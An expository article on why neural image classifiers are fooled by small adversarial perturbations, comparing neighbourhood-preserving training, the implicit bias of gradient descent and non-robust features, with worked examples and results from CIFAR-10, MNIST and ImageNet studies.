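1. Find the eight training images nearest to x and list their distances from x according to MoCo. Normalise the list so that only the relative distances matter, and call it P.
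2. List the distances from x to the same eight images in the classifier's own embedding. Normalise this list too, and call it Q.
3. Add a penalty to the loss for the difference between the two lists:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ · difference(P, Q)

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose a cat photograph has three neighbours instead of eight: two other cats and a deer, at MoCo distances of 2, 3 and 5. Dividing each distance by the total of 10 gives P = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). In the classifier's embedding, the distances are 1, 1 and 18, because training has pulled the cats together and pushed the deer away. Dividing by the total of 20 gives Q = (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The entries of P and Q differ by 0.15, 0.25 and 0.4, and the sum of the squared differences is 0.245. To reduce the penalty, training would have to bring the deer relatively closer and let the two cats spread out a little.

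Wei and colleagues also found that this difference rises during training while cross-entropy falls, which supports their claim that ordinary training doesn't preserve neighbourhoods. However, the example shows that the difference can be large even when a cat's nearest cats have moved closer to it. A rising difference means that relative distances have changed, but it doesn't show that similar training images have moved far apart, and it doesn't measure what happens to perturbed images.

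### How much robustness the extra term adds

The main test without adversarial training used CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. CW is the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Attack | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with the neighbour term |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 3.68% | 62.53% |
| PGD | 6.26% | 28.00% |
| AutoAttack | 2.44% | 15.11% |

The neighbour term helps under all three attacks, but much more under CW (almost 59 percentage points) than under AutoAttack (less than 13).

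The lowest figure is the most informative because an image counts as robust only if no perturbation within the budget changes its label. One successful attack proves that an image is not robust, while a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that works. At least 47% of the test images survived CW but not AutoAttack, so CW missed an adversarial example within the budget for each of them.

The ordinary network didn't have this problem, as all three attacks gave results within four points of one another. The neighbour term therefore seems to make adversarial examples harder to find as well as somewhat rarer. A likely reason is gradient masking, where the gradient near an image becomes too flat or misleading for an attacker to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist there.

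Mixup, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives an even clearer warning about CW. It trains the network on blends of two random training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λ·xᵢ + (1 − λ)·xⱼ and ỹ = λ·yᵢ + (1 − λ)·yⱼ

In this formula, λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% deer gets the label "70% cat, 30% deer". This makes the loss depend on the network's output along the straight lines between training images. Zhang and colleagues found that mixup produced smaller gradients and fewer wrong predictions on those lines, and it reduced the test error of one CIFAR-10 network from 5.6% to 4.2%. But it leaves the output unconstrained in nearly all other directions. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a network trained with mixup had an accuracy of 47.78% under the CW attack but only 0.17% under AutoAttack.

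The PGD results are also inconsistent. The main results give 28.00% for the version that uses Euclidean distance, but a separate comparison in the same paper gives 15.87%, and Wei and colleagues don't explain the difference. The lower figure is close to the AutoAttack result. There seems to be no independent replication that could settle which is right.

Even 15% is well above 2%, so the neighbour term probably adds some real robustness, though far less than adversarial training does. *Topology-preserving Adversarial Training for Alleviating Natural Accuracy Degradation* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports 48.95% accuracy under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 network with plain adversarial training. That network was larger, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the perturbation budget was also about four times as large.

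### Does it matter that the neighbours are near?

If robustness comes from preserving neighbourhoods, the method should work much better with near neighbours than with distant images. Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing the nearest neighbours with random training images. The random images gave about two thirds of the improvement that the nearest neighbours gave.

Near neighbours therefore do help, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on them. The classifier may be learning the general arrangement of MoCo's embedding, which it could pick up from any set of distances. MoCo learned without class labels, so copying its distances may stop the classifier from relying so heavily on whatever separates the ten classes most easily. Or almost any extra penalty on the embedding might have helped a bit. Copying distances from an untrained network instead would help to separate these explanations.

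Wei and colleagues also combined their term with adversarial training and report an improvement over their baselines. In this version, they compute P from the classifier's own embeddings of clean images instead of MoCo's distances. On CIFAR-100, the combined method reached 28.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the 29.33% of an earlier method, LBGAT. LBGAT guides an adversarially trained network with the logits of an ordinary one and includes no term for neighbours.

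Mi and colleagues test a similar idea, though their work is not a replication. They train an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one side by side, and add a penalty when the pattern of neighbours in the second differs from that in the first. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.95% to 50.89% with plain adversarial training, and from 51.91% to 53.09% with TRADES. Its main purpose was to improve accuracy on clean images, which rose by two to three points.

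One of their results fits the first view less well. They classified each clean test image by a vote among its 30 nearest neighbours in the embedding, and used the vote's accuracy to measure how well the network arranged its images. The ordinary network scored 94.94% and the TRADES network only 85.58%, yet the ordinary network's accuracy under attack was zero. The vote measures whether neighbours have the right labels, not whether the network has preserved their distances, so it differs from P and Q. But the result shows that a network can group clean images well by class and still have no resistance to small perturbations.

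### Why neighbouring images leave the gap open

The two networks A and B show why this can happen. The bump is zero at every training image, so A and B give the same distances between all training images and therefore have the same Q, penalty and total loss. The neighbour term adds conditions only at the training images. It can make a network more robust only by leading training to a different solution that happens to behave better inside the ε-ball.

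Even the closest training images of different classes are about 27 times as far apart as the perturbation budget of 2/255, so it is a lot to expect the training loss to constrain the network within that budget of each image. The distances between training images could help control the network inside this ball if it changed smoothly from one image to the next, but whether it does is in question.

Normalising the distances creates another gap, because the penalty no longer depends on their scale. In the three-neighbour example, embedding distances of 20, 30 and 50 give Q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the same as P, so the penalty is zero. It is also zero for distances of 200, 300 and 500. Stretching the entire embedding is harmless, as the first section showed, but the network could also stretch the neighbourhood of one image much more than the rest, and the penalty for that image would stay at zero.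 The term therefore does not provide the limit on the local Lipschitz constant L that the guarantee in the first section needs.

P comes from distances in MoCo's embedding, although Wei and colleagues describe their aim as preserving the structure of the input space. These distances are probably a better guide to what a picture shows than pixel distances, which can be large when a picture shifts sideways. However, MoCo is also a neural network that learned from a finite set of pictures. Sabour and colleagues could move embeddings a long way even in networks with random weights, so there is little reason to assume that small perturbations leave MoCo's embeddings in place.

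One way to constrain the space around the training images is to include points between them in training. *Manifold attack* creates artificial points, chooses them adversarially, and applies the structure-preserving term to them as well. Adversarial training constrains the space more directly, by computing the loss at the worst point an attack can find in the ε-ball. If the attack finds p, network B has a much higher loss than network A.

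### Preserving the actual distances

Beshkov and colleagues remove the problem of stretching by comparing actual distances instead of normalised ones. Their loss is

α · cross-entropy + β · (1/N²) · Σ (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ‖h(xᵢ) − h(xⱼ)‖)²

where the sum covers only pairs of images from the same class. If a cat's three neighbours were all cats, at input distances of 2, 3 and 5 and embedding distances of 20, 30 and 50, the squared differences would be 324, 729 and 2,025. The normalised lists of Wei and colleagues would be identical in this case. <!-- -->Pairs from different classes are free, which allows the network to move the classes apart.

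An isometry is a function that preserves all distances. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, because the output never changes by more than the input. Beshkov and colleagues use this to explain why their networks should resist attacks. But their argument requires the function to preserve the distance between every pair of points in the region, and training compares only pairs of training images, so networks A and B again have the same loss. Both images in each pair also come from the same class, which further weakens the argument because a successful attack moves an image from one class to another.

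They tested the method on MNIST with a network of four layers of 100 units. Accuracy under both FGSM and PGD improved clearly as β increased, but accuracy on clean digits fell:

| β | Accuracy on clean digits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.01% |
| 0.1 | 96.65% |
| 1 | 95.88% |
| 10 | 88.16% |

The PGD test is hard to interpret. It allowed changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every digit into the same plain grey square. A classifier has to give that square a single label, so it can't be robust on more than about one digit in ten. Accuracy well above that would mean the attack hadn't used the full change allowed. With the smallest step size, ten steps could change a pixel by only 0.1. The results show that the distance term makes these particular attacks less effective, but not how many adversarial examples remain.

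Beshkov and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the explanation, which is that it is unclear how large the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is. If ordinary networks turned out to be even flatter than theirs almost everywhere, with only a few breaking points, the improvement would need a different explanation.

### Building the neighbours into the network

A network can use neighbours when it makes a prediction as well as during training. Liu, Malon and colleagues argue in *Improving neural network robustness through neighborhood preserving layers* (2021) that much of the fragility comes from the fully connected layers near the end of a network, which have many parameters and can have large gradients. They replace the first of these layers with a table of stored examples.

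The early layers still turn a picture into a long embedding, with 512 values in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The table contains the long embedding of each training image together with a short one of 8 or 16 values. Training adjusts the short embeddings so that they give good classifications and have similar neighbours to the long ones. For a new picture, the network finds the nearest long embeddings in the table and takes a weighted average of the matching short ones:

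short(x) = Σ wᵢ · shortᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−distance to stored example i)

The early layers and the final classifier remain ordinary neural networks.

This does constrain the space between stored examples, because an average can't lie outside the region that the stored embeddings span. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the slope of this step, which holds with high probability when there are enough examples. With the exponential weights above, the limit is about twice the largest norm among the nearby short embeddings. But it covers only the step from the long embedding to the short one. The slope of the whole network also depends on the early layers, which the proof doesn't limit. If they contain a bump that moves p among the long embeddings of deer, the table will return the short embedding of a deer.

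The experiments nevertheless seem to show a dramatic improvement. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies under PGD, with 16 values in the short embedding:

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Fully connected layer | Table of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.43% | 77.76% |
| 0.05 | 20.50% | 66.10% |
| 0.1 | 8.06% | 62.04% |
| 0.2 | 5.57% | 59.91% |

The last row is hard to believe. Its budget of 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times the usual size, and the network had no adversarial training. For comparison, the network that Mi and colleagues trained with plain adversarial training scored 53.45% under PGD at about 8/255. Accuracy also falls by only about six points when the budget grows from 0.05 to 0.2. A real defence should weaken much more over that range, so it is more likely that PGD stopped making progress.

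The design may explain this, because the gradient describes how the average changes only while the nearest stored examples stay the same. It doesn't describe what happens when a different example becomes one of the nearest, so an attacker who follows it may miss a small change that would move the input into another class. Liu and colleagues tested only PGD, which is gradient-based, and an attack that doesn't rely on gradients would be a much better test.

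### Why the failures are so regular

The first view convincingly explains why ordinary training permits large displacements, but it is much weaker at explaining why they occur. The loss does not favor network A over network B, and it would be just as low if the embedding were perfectly smooth within every ε-ball.

The training loss also doesn't depend on test images, yet the ordinary network of Mi and colleagues classified 94.46% of them correctly. Something about the network or its training must extend what it learned to new photographs. It is puzzling that this works for a photograph of a different cat but fails for a barely altered copy of a training photograph.

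The failures are also too consistent to be accidents. Szegedy and colleagues never found a network with a smooth neighbourhood around even one image, and many adversarial examples fool several networks at once. If training filled the unconstrained space more or less at random, we would expect some neighbourhoods to be smooth and the pockets to be in different places in different networks.

Real adversarial examples are also easier to find than the one in network B. The bump is zero all around the photograph x, so the gradient there is the same as in A and an attacker can't use it to locate p. In real networks, a step along the gradient at the original image often moves it towards a wrong label, and a single small step can be enough to change the classification. The gradient at the training images therefore already reveals directions in which ordinary networks fail. Since the loss is the same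 for A and B, something else must determine which kind of network training produces, and one candidate is gradient descent.

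## Second view: gradient descent selects fragile solutions

Gradient descent trains a network by changing its parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. When many networks fit the training data, the one it reaches depends on the starting point and the path. Researchers call its tendency to reach some of these networks rather than others the implicit bias of gradient descent, because the loss doesn't specify it. They usually credit this bias for good accuracy on new images. On the second view, it also leads to decision boundaries that lie close to the data, even when a network with a more distant boundary would fit the data just as well.

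### Weights that training never changes

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, labelled t = +1 and t = −1, whose output is w · x. With cross-entropy and step size η, one step of gradient descent changes w by

η · Σ tᵢxᵢ / (1 + exp(tᵢ w · xᵢ)).

Every term in the sum is a multiple of a training input. Suppose k of the input values are zero in every training picture, like pixels that are always black. The k weights that multiply those values then never change during training. If they started as random numbers with standard deviation σ, they keep those random values.

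These leftover weights have no effect on any picture with the same black pixels, but an attacker can change those pixels. Together the weights form a vector of length about σ√k, so a perturbation of length δ along that vector shifts the output by about

δσ√k.

For k = 3,000, √k is about 55. A common choice of σ is 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so σ is about 0.018. The shift is then about 0.99δ, so a perturbation of length 4.05 is enough to cancel an output of 4. A random perturbation of the same length in the same pixels typically shifts the output by only 0.07. Real networks show a similar contrast between attacks and noise. The perturbation length matches real attacks less well, because 4 is small compared with the length of a whole image but larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

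Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Each of the m hidden neurons computes max(0, w · x), a function called ReLU, and the output adds up the results with fixed positive or negative signs. They assume that training changes only the first layer and that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace, a flat slice of the input space that misses ℓ of its d directions. At any input in the subspace, the slope of the output in the missing directions is then very likely to be at least

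√(share of neurons that are active · ℓ / 2d).

With half the neurons active, ℓ = 3,000 and d = 3,072, this is about 0.49.

A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that a small step will change the label, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that does change the label, and its direction is the same for every input. But the theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d). For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image with ℓ = 3,000, this limits m, the number of hidden neurons, to at most eight. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push towards the other class, the theorem limits the perturbation's length to about 46 times the output, while an image whose 3,072 values are all about 1 in size has a length of only 55. The theorem is mainly about how these lengths scale. As d grows, the image's length grows like √d, while the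 perturbation can stay much shorter. Melamed and colleagues describe the limit on m as a weakness of their proof technique.

If leftover weights cause the problem, making them smaller should help. Melamed and colleagues prove that the slope in the missing directions falls in proportion to the size of the initial weights. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, also helps because it multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 50,000 steps shrink them to about 8% of their original size.

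They also trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the network harder to fool with an unrestricted PGD attack, but had almost no effect when the attack had to stay within the 32 dimensions. Unrestricted attacks therefore use directions in which the data never vary, but removing that weakness doesn't remove the others. Image classifiers are also routinely trained with weight decay and are still easy to fool.

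Real images lie only approximately in such a subspace. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 directions contain 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 contain the remaining 5%, so most of the weights along them receive a weak gradient instead of none.

### A wide margin in the wrong space

A well-known theorem seems to contradict the second view. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers without a constant term, on data that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. It shows that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss gradually turns w towards the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this result to explain why such classifiers do well on new data. *Convergence of Gradient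 Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the result does not hold for losses that decrease too slowly as the lead grows.

In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) argue that gradient descent can maximise a margin and still put the boundary close to the data because most classifiers include a constant term b. The theorem still applies if we append a 1 to every input and treat b as another weight, but gradient descent then maximises the margin in this larger space. It minimises ‖w‖² + b² while giving every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side, whereas maximising the margin in the original space requires minimising ‖w‖² alone under the same constraint, with b free.

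The difference can be large even with two training points, one at (11, 1) and the other, from the opposite class, at (9, 1):

| Solution | w | b | ‖w‖² + b² | Distance from boundary to points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest margin in the original space | (1, 0) | −10 | 101 | 1 |
| Limit of gradient descent | (1, −5) | −5 | 51 | 0.20 |

Both solutions give the points scores of exactly 1 and −1. The second coordinate doesn't help tell the points apart, yet gradient descent gives it five times as much weight as the first, because using it as a second constant term avoids the need for a large b. If the second coordinate had been 0 for both points, its weight would have received no gradient, as in the earlier example.

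The general theorem covers training points that share fixed values Δₖ in several perpendicular directions. If γ is the widest possible margin and B is the constant term that training reaches, the margin is at most

1 / √(1/γ² + B² · ΣΔₖ²).

Nar and colleagues conclude that the margin is likely to get worse as the data vary in fewer directions, because the sum then has more terms. This doesn't always follow, since B also depends on the shared values. If the second coordinate is 100 instead of 1 for both points, B shrinks to about −0.001 and the margin rises to 0.995.

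The argument applies to a neural network's last layer only if the embeddings vary in few directions. Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and found that its 84-value embeddings varied in only two directions under gradient descent with momentum. With the optimiser Adam or batch normalisation, about 20 directions covered almost all the variance.

A narrow margin in the embedding space explains why a small movement of the embedding can change the label, but not why embeddings move much farther, from one cluster to another, as Su and colleagues found.

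The proposed remedy, differential training, applies the loss to differences between points of opposite classes. In the example, (11, 1) − (9, 1) = (2, 0), so the shared coordinate disappears, and gradient descent finds the widest margin in the original space. For a neural network the same idea failed at first. The margin between the embeddings could be wide while the margin between the images stayed narrow, because nothing limited how steeply the embedding changed with the input. Nar and colleagues then switched to a squared loss:

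The sum Σ (w · h(xᵢ) − w · h(yⱼ) − 1)² is over all pairs of an image xᵢ from one class and an image yⱼ from the other.

On CIFAR-10 planes and horses, differential training reached 94.65% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 93.65% for ordinary cross-entropy. PGD found adversarial examples for most images after cross-entropy training, but failed on most training and test images after differential training. The Carlini-Wagner attack also did much less damage to the network trained with differential training.

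The test changed both the pairing of images and the shape of the loss, so it can't show that the pairing caused the gain. The first attempt, which kept the logarithmic loss and changed only the pairing, didn't work. Both attacks also follow gradients, so gradient masking could make the gain look larger than it is. Nar and colleagues themselves say that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy.

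### Robust networks that training doesn't reach

The second view is most convincing where a robust network provably exists and gradient descent provably ends up somewhere else. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, construct such a case. They study networks N with one hidden ReLU layer and two classes, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems show that once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, its parameters θ approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

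minimise ‖θ‖² subject to tᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

This is again a maximum-margin problem, but the margin is now in parameter space. It favors networks that classify the training data correctly with small weights, and the decision boundaries of such networks can still be close to the images.

A simple example shows how the two goals conflict. Let each input have 10,000 values, and let each of the 10,000 training inputs have the value 100 in its own position and zero everywhere else. Half the inputs belong to each class. Networks C and D both have one neuron per training input, which adds to the output for one class and subtracts from it for the other:

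- In C, neuron j computes max(0, xⱼ/50 − 1).
- In D, neuron j computes max(0, xⱼ/100).

Both networks give exactly 1 or −1 on every training input. In C, the constant −1 keeps a neuron switched off until its input value reaches 50, so no perturbation shorter than 50 can change a label. In D, every neuron responds to any positive value. Adding 0.04 to the 5,000 positions of the other class raises each of their neurons by just 0.0004, but together they change the output from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 0.04 × √5,000, or about 2.8. D is much more fragile, yet its squared parameters add up to about half as much as C's because it doesn't need the constants. D is therefore a better solution than C to the maximum-margin problem.

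The general theorem applies to m training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A network exists that withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d, which is the best any network could do. But every network that satisfies the first-order conditions changes its answer on every training input after a perturbation z with

z = η · Σ tᵢxᵢ and ‖z‖ = O(√(d/m)),

provided that each class has at least a fixed share of the inputs. Here η is a positive scaling factor, and the attacker subtracts z from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. The result holds for any number of neurons and any starting point.

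The proof uses the first-order conditions, which force each neuron's weights to be a weighted sum of training inputs. For an input of class +1, the network's output is exactly 1. Subtracting z lowers the input to every neuron that raises the output and increases the input to every neuron that lowers it. Some of the neurons that lower the output may be switched off at first, so Vardi and colleagues divide the step into two parts. The first part brings all of these neurons at least to the point of switching on, and the second reduces the output by at least 2, so it ends at −1 or below.

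The theorem requires m ≤ d, but CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as input values. In experiments with random points, Vardi and colleagues found that even with d^1.5 points, one short perturbation changed the labels of all the points on the margin, which were at least 92% of the total. Varying the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. However, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰.

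The theorem also covers only training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs. The data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The number of training points can now be much larger than d. Networks that satisfy the same conditions classify new points correctly, so the implicit bias prevents harmful overfitting. But a perturbation of length O(√(d/k)) changes the predicted label of almost every new point, even though another network withstands any perturbation of length up to √d/8.

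This is because the robust network has a separate neuron for each cluster, and only one of them is active near any given point, so an attacker can push in only one useful direction. The trained network responds to all k cluster directions at once, much as a linear classifier would, so tiny pushes along many of these directions add up.

Giving each new point the label of its nearest training point is robust here if the clusters are tight, as Frei and colleagues point out. This bears on the first view because the neighbourhoods of the training points in their data contain all the information needed for a robust classifier, yet gradient flow doesn't produce one.

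These theorems also help explain why the same adversarial example often fools several networks. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it fools every network that training can produce, whatever the network's size or starting weights.

### When the embedding jumps as well

In network D, the attack changes the label but moves the embedding by only about 0.028, roughly 2% of the distance between the embeddings of any two training inputs (1.41). In real networks, attacks move the embedding much farther, from one cluster to another.

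Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, describe a related network in which a small perturbation does move an input far in embedding space. Their data again form clusters, which they call subclasses, and the K cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1. They conjecture that training a ReLU network from very small weights aligns its neurons with just two directions, the average of the centres in each class.

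Suppose K = 100, with 50 subclasses in each class, and each input is described by its coordinates along the 100 centres. The embedding is then effectively two numbers, the sum of the coordinates for each class, with negative sums replaced by zero. An input at the centre of the first subclass has one coordinate of 1 and 99 of 0, so its embedding is (1, 0). Every other centre in its class also has the embedding (1, 0), and every centre in the other class has (0, 1), as in neural collapse.

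Subtracting 0.02 from each of the 50 coordinates of the input's own class and adding 0.02 to each of the other 50 gives a perturbation of length 0.02 × √100 = 0.2. The first sum becomes 0.98 − 49 × 0.02 = 0, and the second becomes 50 × 0.02 = 1, so the embedding moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the point for the other class. Moving the input 14% of the distance between two centres therefore moves the embedding the whole distance between the classes. Half this perturbation is enough to reach the decision boundary.

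Min and Vidal argue that this outcome isn't inevitable and depends on the activation function. They replace ReLU with

max(0, w · x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹,

which gives ordinary ReLU for p = 1. With p = 3, a neuron responds much less to inputs that point away from its weights. This also changes how it learns. Early in training, each input that activates a neuron pulls the neuron's direction towards itself (or away, if the input belongs to the other class), with a force proportional to cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between them. If the cosines with two subclass centres are 0.8 and 0.4, the forces are equal for p = 1, so the neuron moves towards an average. For p = 3, they are 0.64 and 0.16, so the nearer centre tends to win and the neuron specialises.

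If each neuron specialises in one subclass and p = 3, the same perturbation of 0.2 lowers the output only from 1 to 0.98³ − 50 × 0.02³, or about 0.94, and the displacement is about 0.04. Min and Vidal prove that such a network withstands almost any perturbation shorter than √2/2, or about 0.71, when the clusters are tight enough. The ReLU classifier that uses class averages fails at perturbations of length about 1/√K, which is 0.1 here.

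They don't prove that training reaches either network. Their theorem about training covers only the early phase and a dataset made up of the exact centres. Experiments with ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions agree closely with the conjecture. In small networks trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, larger values of p gave more robustness and slightly better accuracy on clean digits. The neurons didn't learn the individual digits, though, so the gain must have a somewhat different cause from the one in the theory.

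*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent produces this kind of averaging in a clustered setting, and reports signs of it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also suggests that more detailed labels can make a network more robust. In the example above, labelling all 100 subclasses separately would train the network to distinguish them. The theory is still developing, and *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) examines how the speed of gradient descent relates to robustness.

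### From idealised clusters to photographs

Averaging over clusters of pixels can't account for the full fragility of real image classifiers, although deeper layers might repeat or amplify the effect. As a rough check, a CIFAR-10 image with the average brightness subtracted has a length of about 14, so the Euclidean budget of 0.50 is about 3.6% of it. For 1/√K to be that small, the data would need nearly 800 perpendicular clusters. But 98 directions contain 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10, which leaves no room for so many clusters of similar size.

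Gradient descent also can't be the only source of fragility. Sabour and colleagues found large displacements in untrained networks, and several theorems that Vardi and colleagues cite show that random ReLU networks have adversarial examples too. The theorems about trained networks show only that training can fit the data well and still fail to find a robust network when one exists.

### On and off the image manifold

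Leftover weights and averaged clusters lead to different predictions about where adversarial examples lie. Researchers often picture realistic images as a thin, curved surface, called the image manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Leftover weights make a network fragile in directions that leave this surface, while averaging makes it fragile in directions that combine the training inputs. In the theorems of Vardi and colleagues, the leftover weights eventually become negligible because they stay fixed while the trained weights grow without limit, but real training stops long before that happens.

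*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. This agrees with the slope theorem of Melamed and colleagues, who proved that the gradient at a point in the data subspace has a large component pointing out of the subspace. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves the subspace, even though no image of the other class lies in that direction.

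But Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. The exact manifold of real images is unknown, so they approximated it as the set of pictures that an image-generating network can produce. Classifiers that were more robust to these examples were also more accurate on new images, and training on the examples improved that accuracy. This makes sense because an adversarial example on the manifold is a realistic picture that the classifier gets wrong, much like an ordinary test error found by deliberate search.

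Unused input directions can't explain adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold. Their perturbations change the picture in ways that real pictures also vary, and some of this variation may help predict the label.

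## Third view: the perturbation carries features that predict the label

Some patterns that help predict a label are too faint for people to see, but a network trained for accuracy will use them. On the third view, attacks work by changing these patterns. An altered cat photograph contains patterns typical of deer photographs, and its embedding moves to the deer cluster because these patterns do predict the label "deer" in the data.

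### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a precise form. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

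E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, even with γ = 0.

For example, suppose a fixed pattern makes each of the 3,072 values in one class's pictures 0.01 brighter or darker than grey, and the other class has the reverse pattern. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each value hides the pattern from people. But a network can multiply each value's difference from grey by the pattern's sign at that position and average the results. This average is about 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, with noise of only 0.1/√3,072, or about 0.0018, so it predicts the label almost perfectly.

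An attacker who changes every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, can move the average from 0.01 to −0.021, well past the typical value for the other class. After scaling, the feature's agreement with the label falls from 0.98 to −2.1. If the pattern had a strength of 0.2 instead, the same attack would reduce the average only to 0.17, and the feature would be robust.

### Training on labels that look wrong

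Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the perturbations of real photographs contain useful features. On CIFAR-10, the experiment had six steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50.
2. Choose a new class for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In the other it is the next class on the list, so cats become deer and deer become dogs.
3. Use PGD to alter the image so that the network assigns it to the new class. The Euclidean budget is 0.5.
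4. Label the altered image with the new class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs and birds, using a budget of 3. These are the accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
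|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 classes in the nine groups are dog breeds.

The last row is the most surprising, because the new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. A person who learned from the same training images would conclude that "deer" is the word for a cat, and would get almost every test image wrong. The network gave the answer that a person would have learned, the next class on the list, for only 16.2% of the test images. In its training data, only the perturbations connected the label "deer" with real deer, so they must contain information that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

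As a check, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network in the first step. The new network then classified only 5.8% of the test images correctly and assigned 65.5% to the next class. The procedure therefore doesn't teach the correct labels by itself, and the result depends on which network the perturbations come from.

### Removing the fragile features

If non-robust features make networks fragile, removing those features from the training images should make networks less fragile, even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues also tested this. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, altered it until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same embedding as x, and gave it x's label.

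The search resembles the one by Sabour and colleagues, but does not limit how much the image may change. Because the starting image is random, any features that the robust network does not use should be unrelated to the label. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset in the same way from the embeddings of an ordinary network.

The table shows the results on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with budgets in the Euclidean norm.

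| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The first three rows all use ordinary training, but only the third gives much robustness. So the data matter, not just the loss and gradient descent. However, making the robust dataset required first training a robust network, so the experiment doesn't offer a way around adversarial training.

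The robustness is also limited. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack and found 18.93% accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, close to the original figure. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was 12.37% in one test and 3.52% in another. They say the original result gave a false sense of robustness, which seems too harsh for the Euclidean case, but the ℓ∞ accuracies are low.

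### Why the same perturbation fools other networks

The third view also explains transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then made adversarial examples for each network from test digits.

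The smallest perturbations that fooled one network, with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, had little effect across the two halves. They caused errors of 5% to 8%, compared with about 2.5% for random noise of that size. Szegedy and colleagues then amplified the same perturbations to 0.1. The table shows the resulting error rates:

| Perturbation, size 0.1 | Network A | Network B | Network C |
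|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C | 27% | 50% | 100% |
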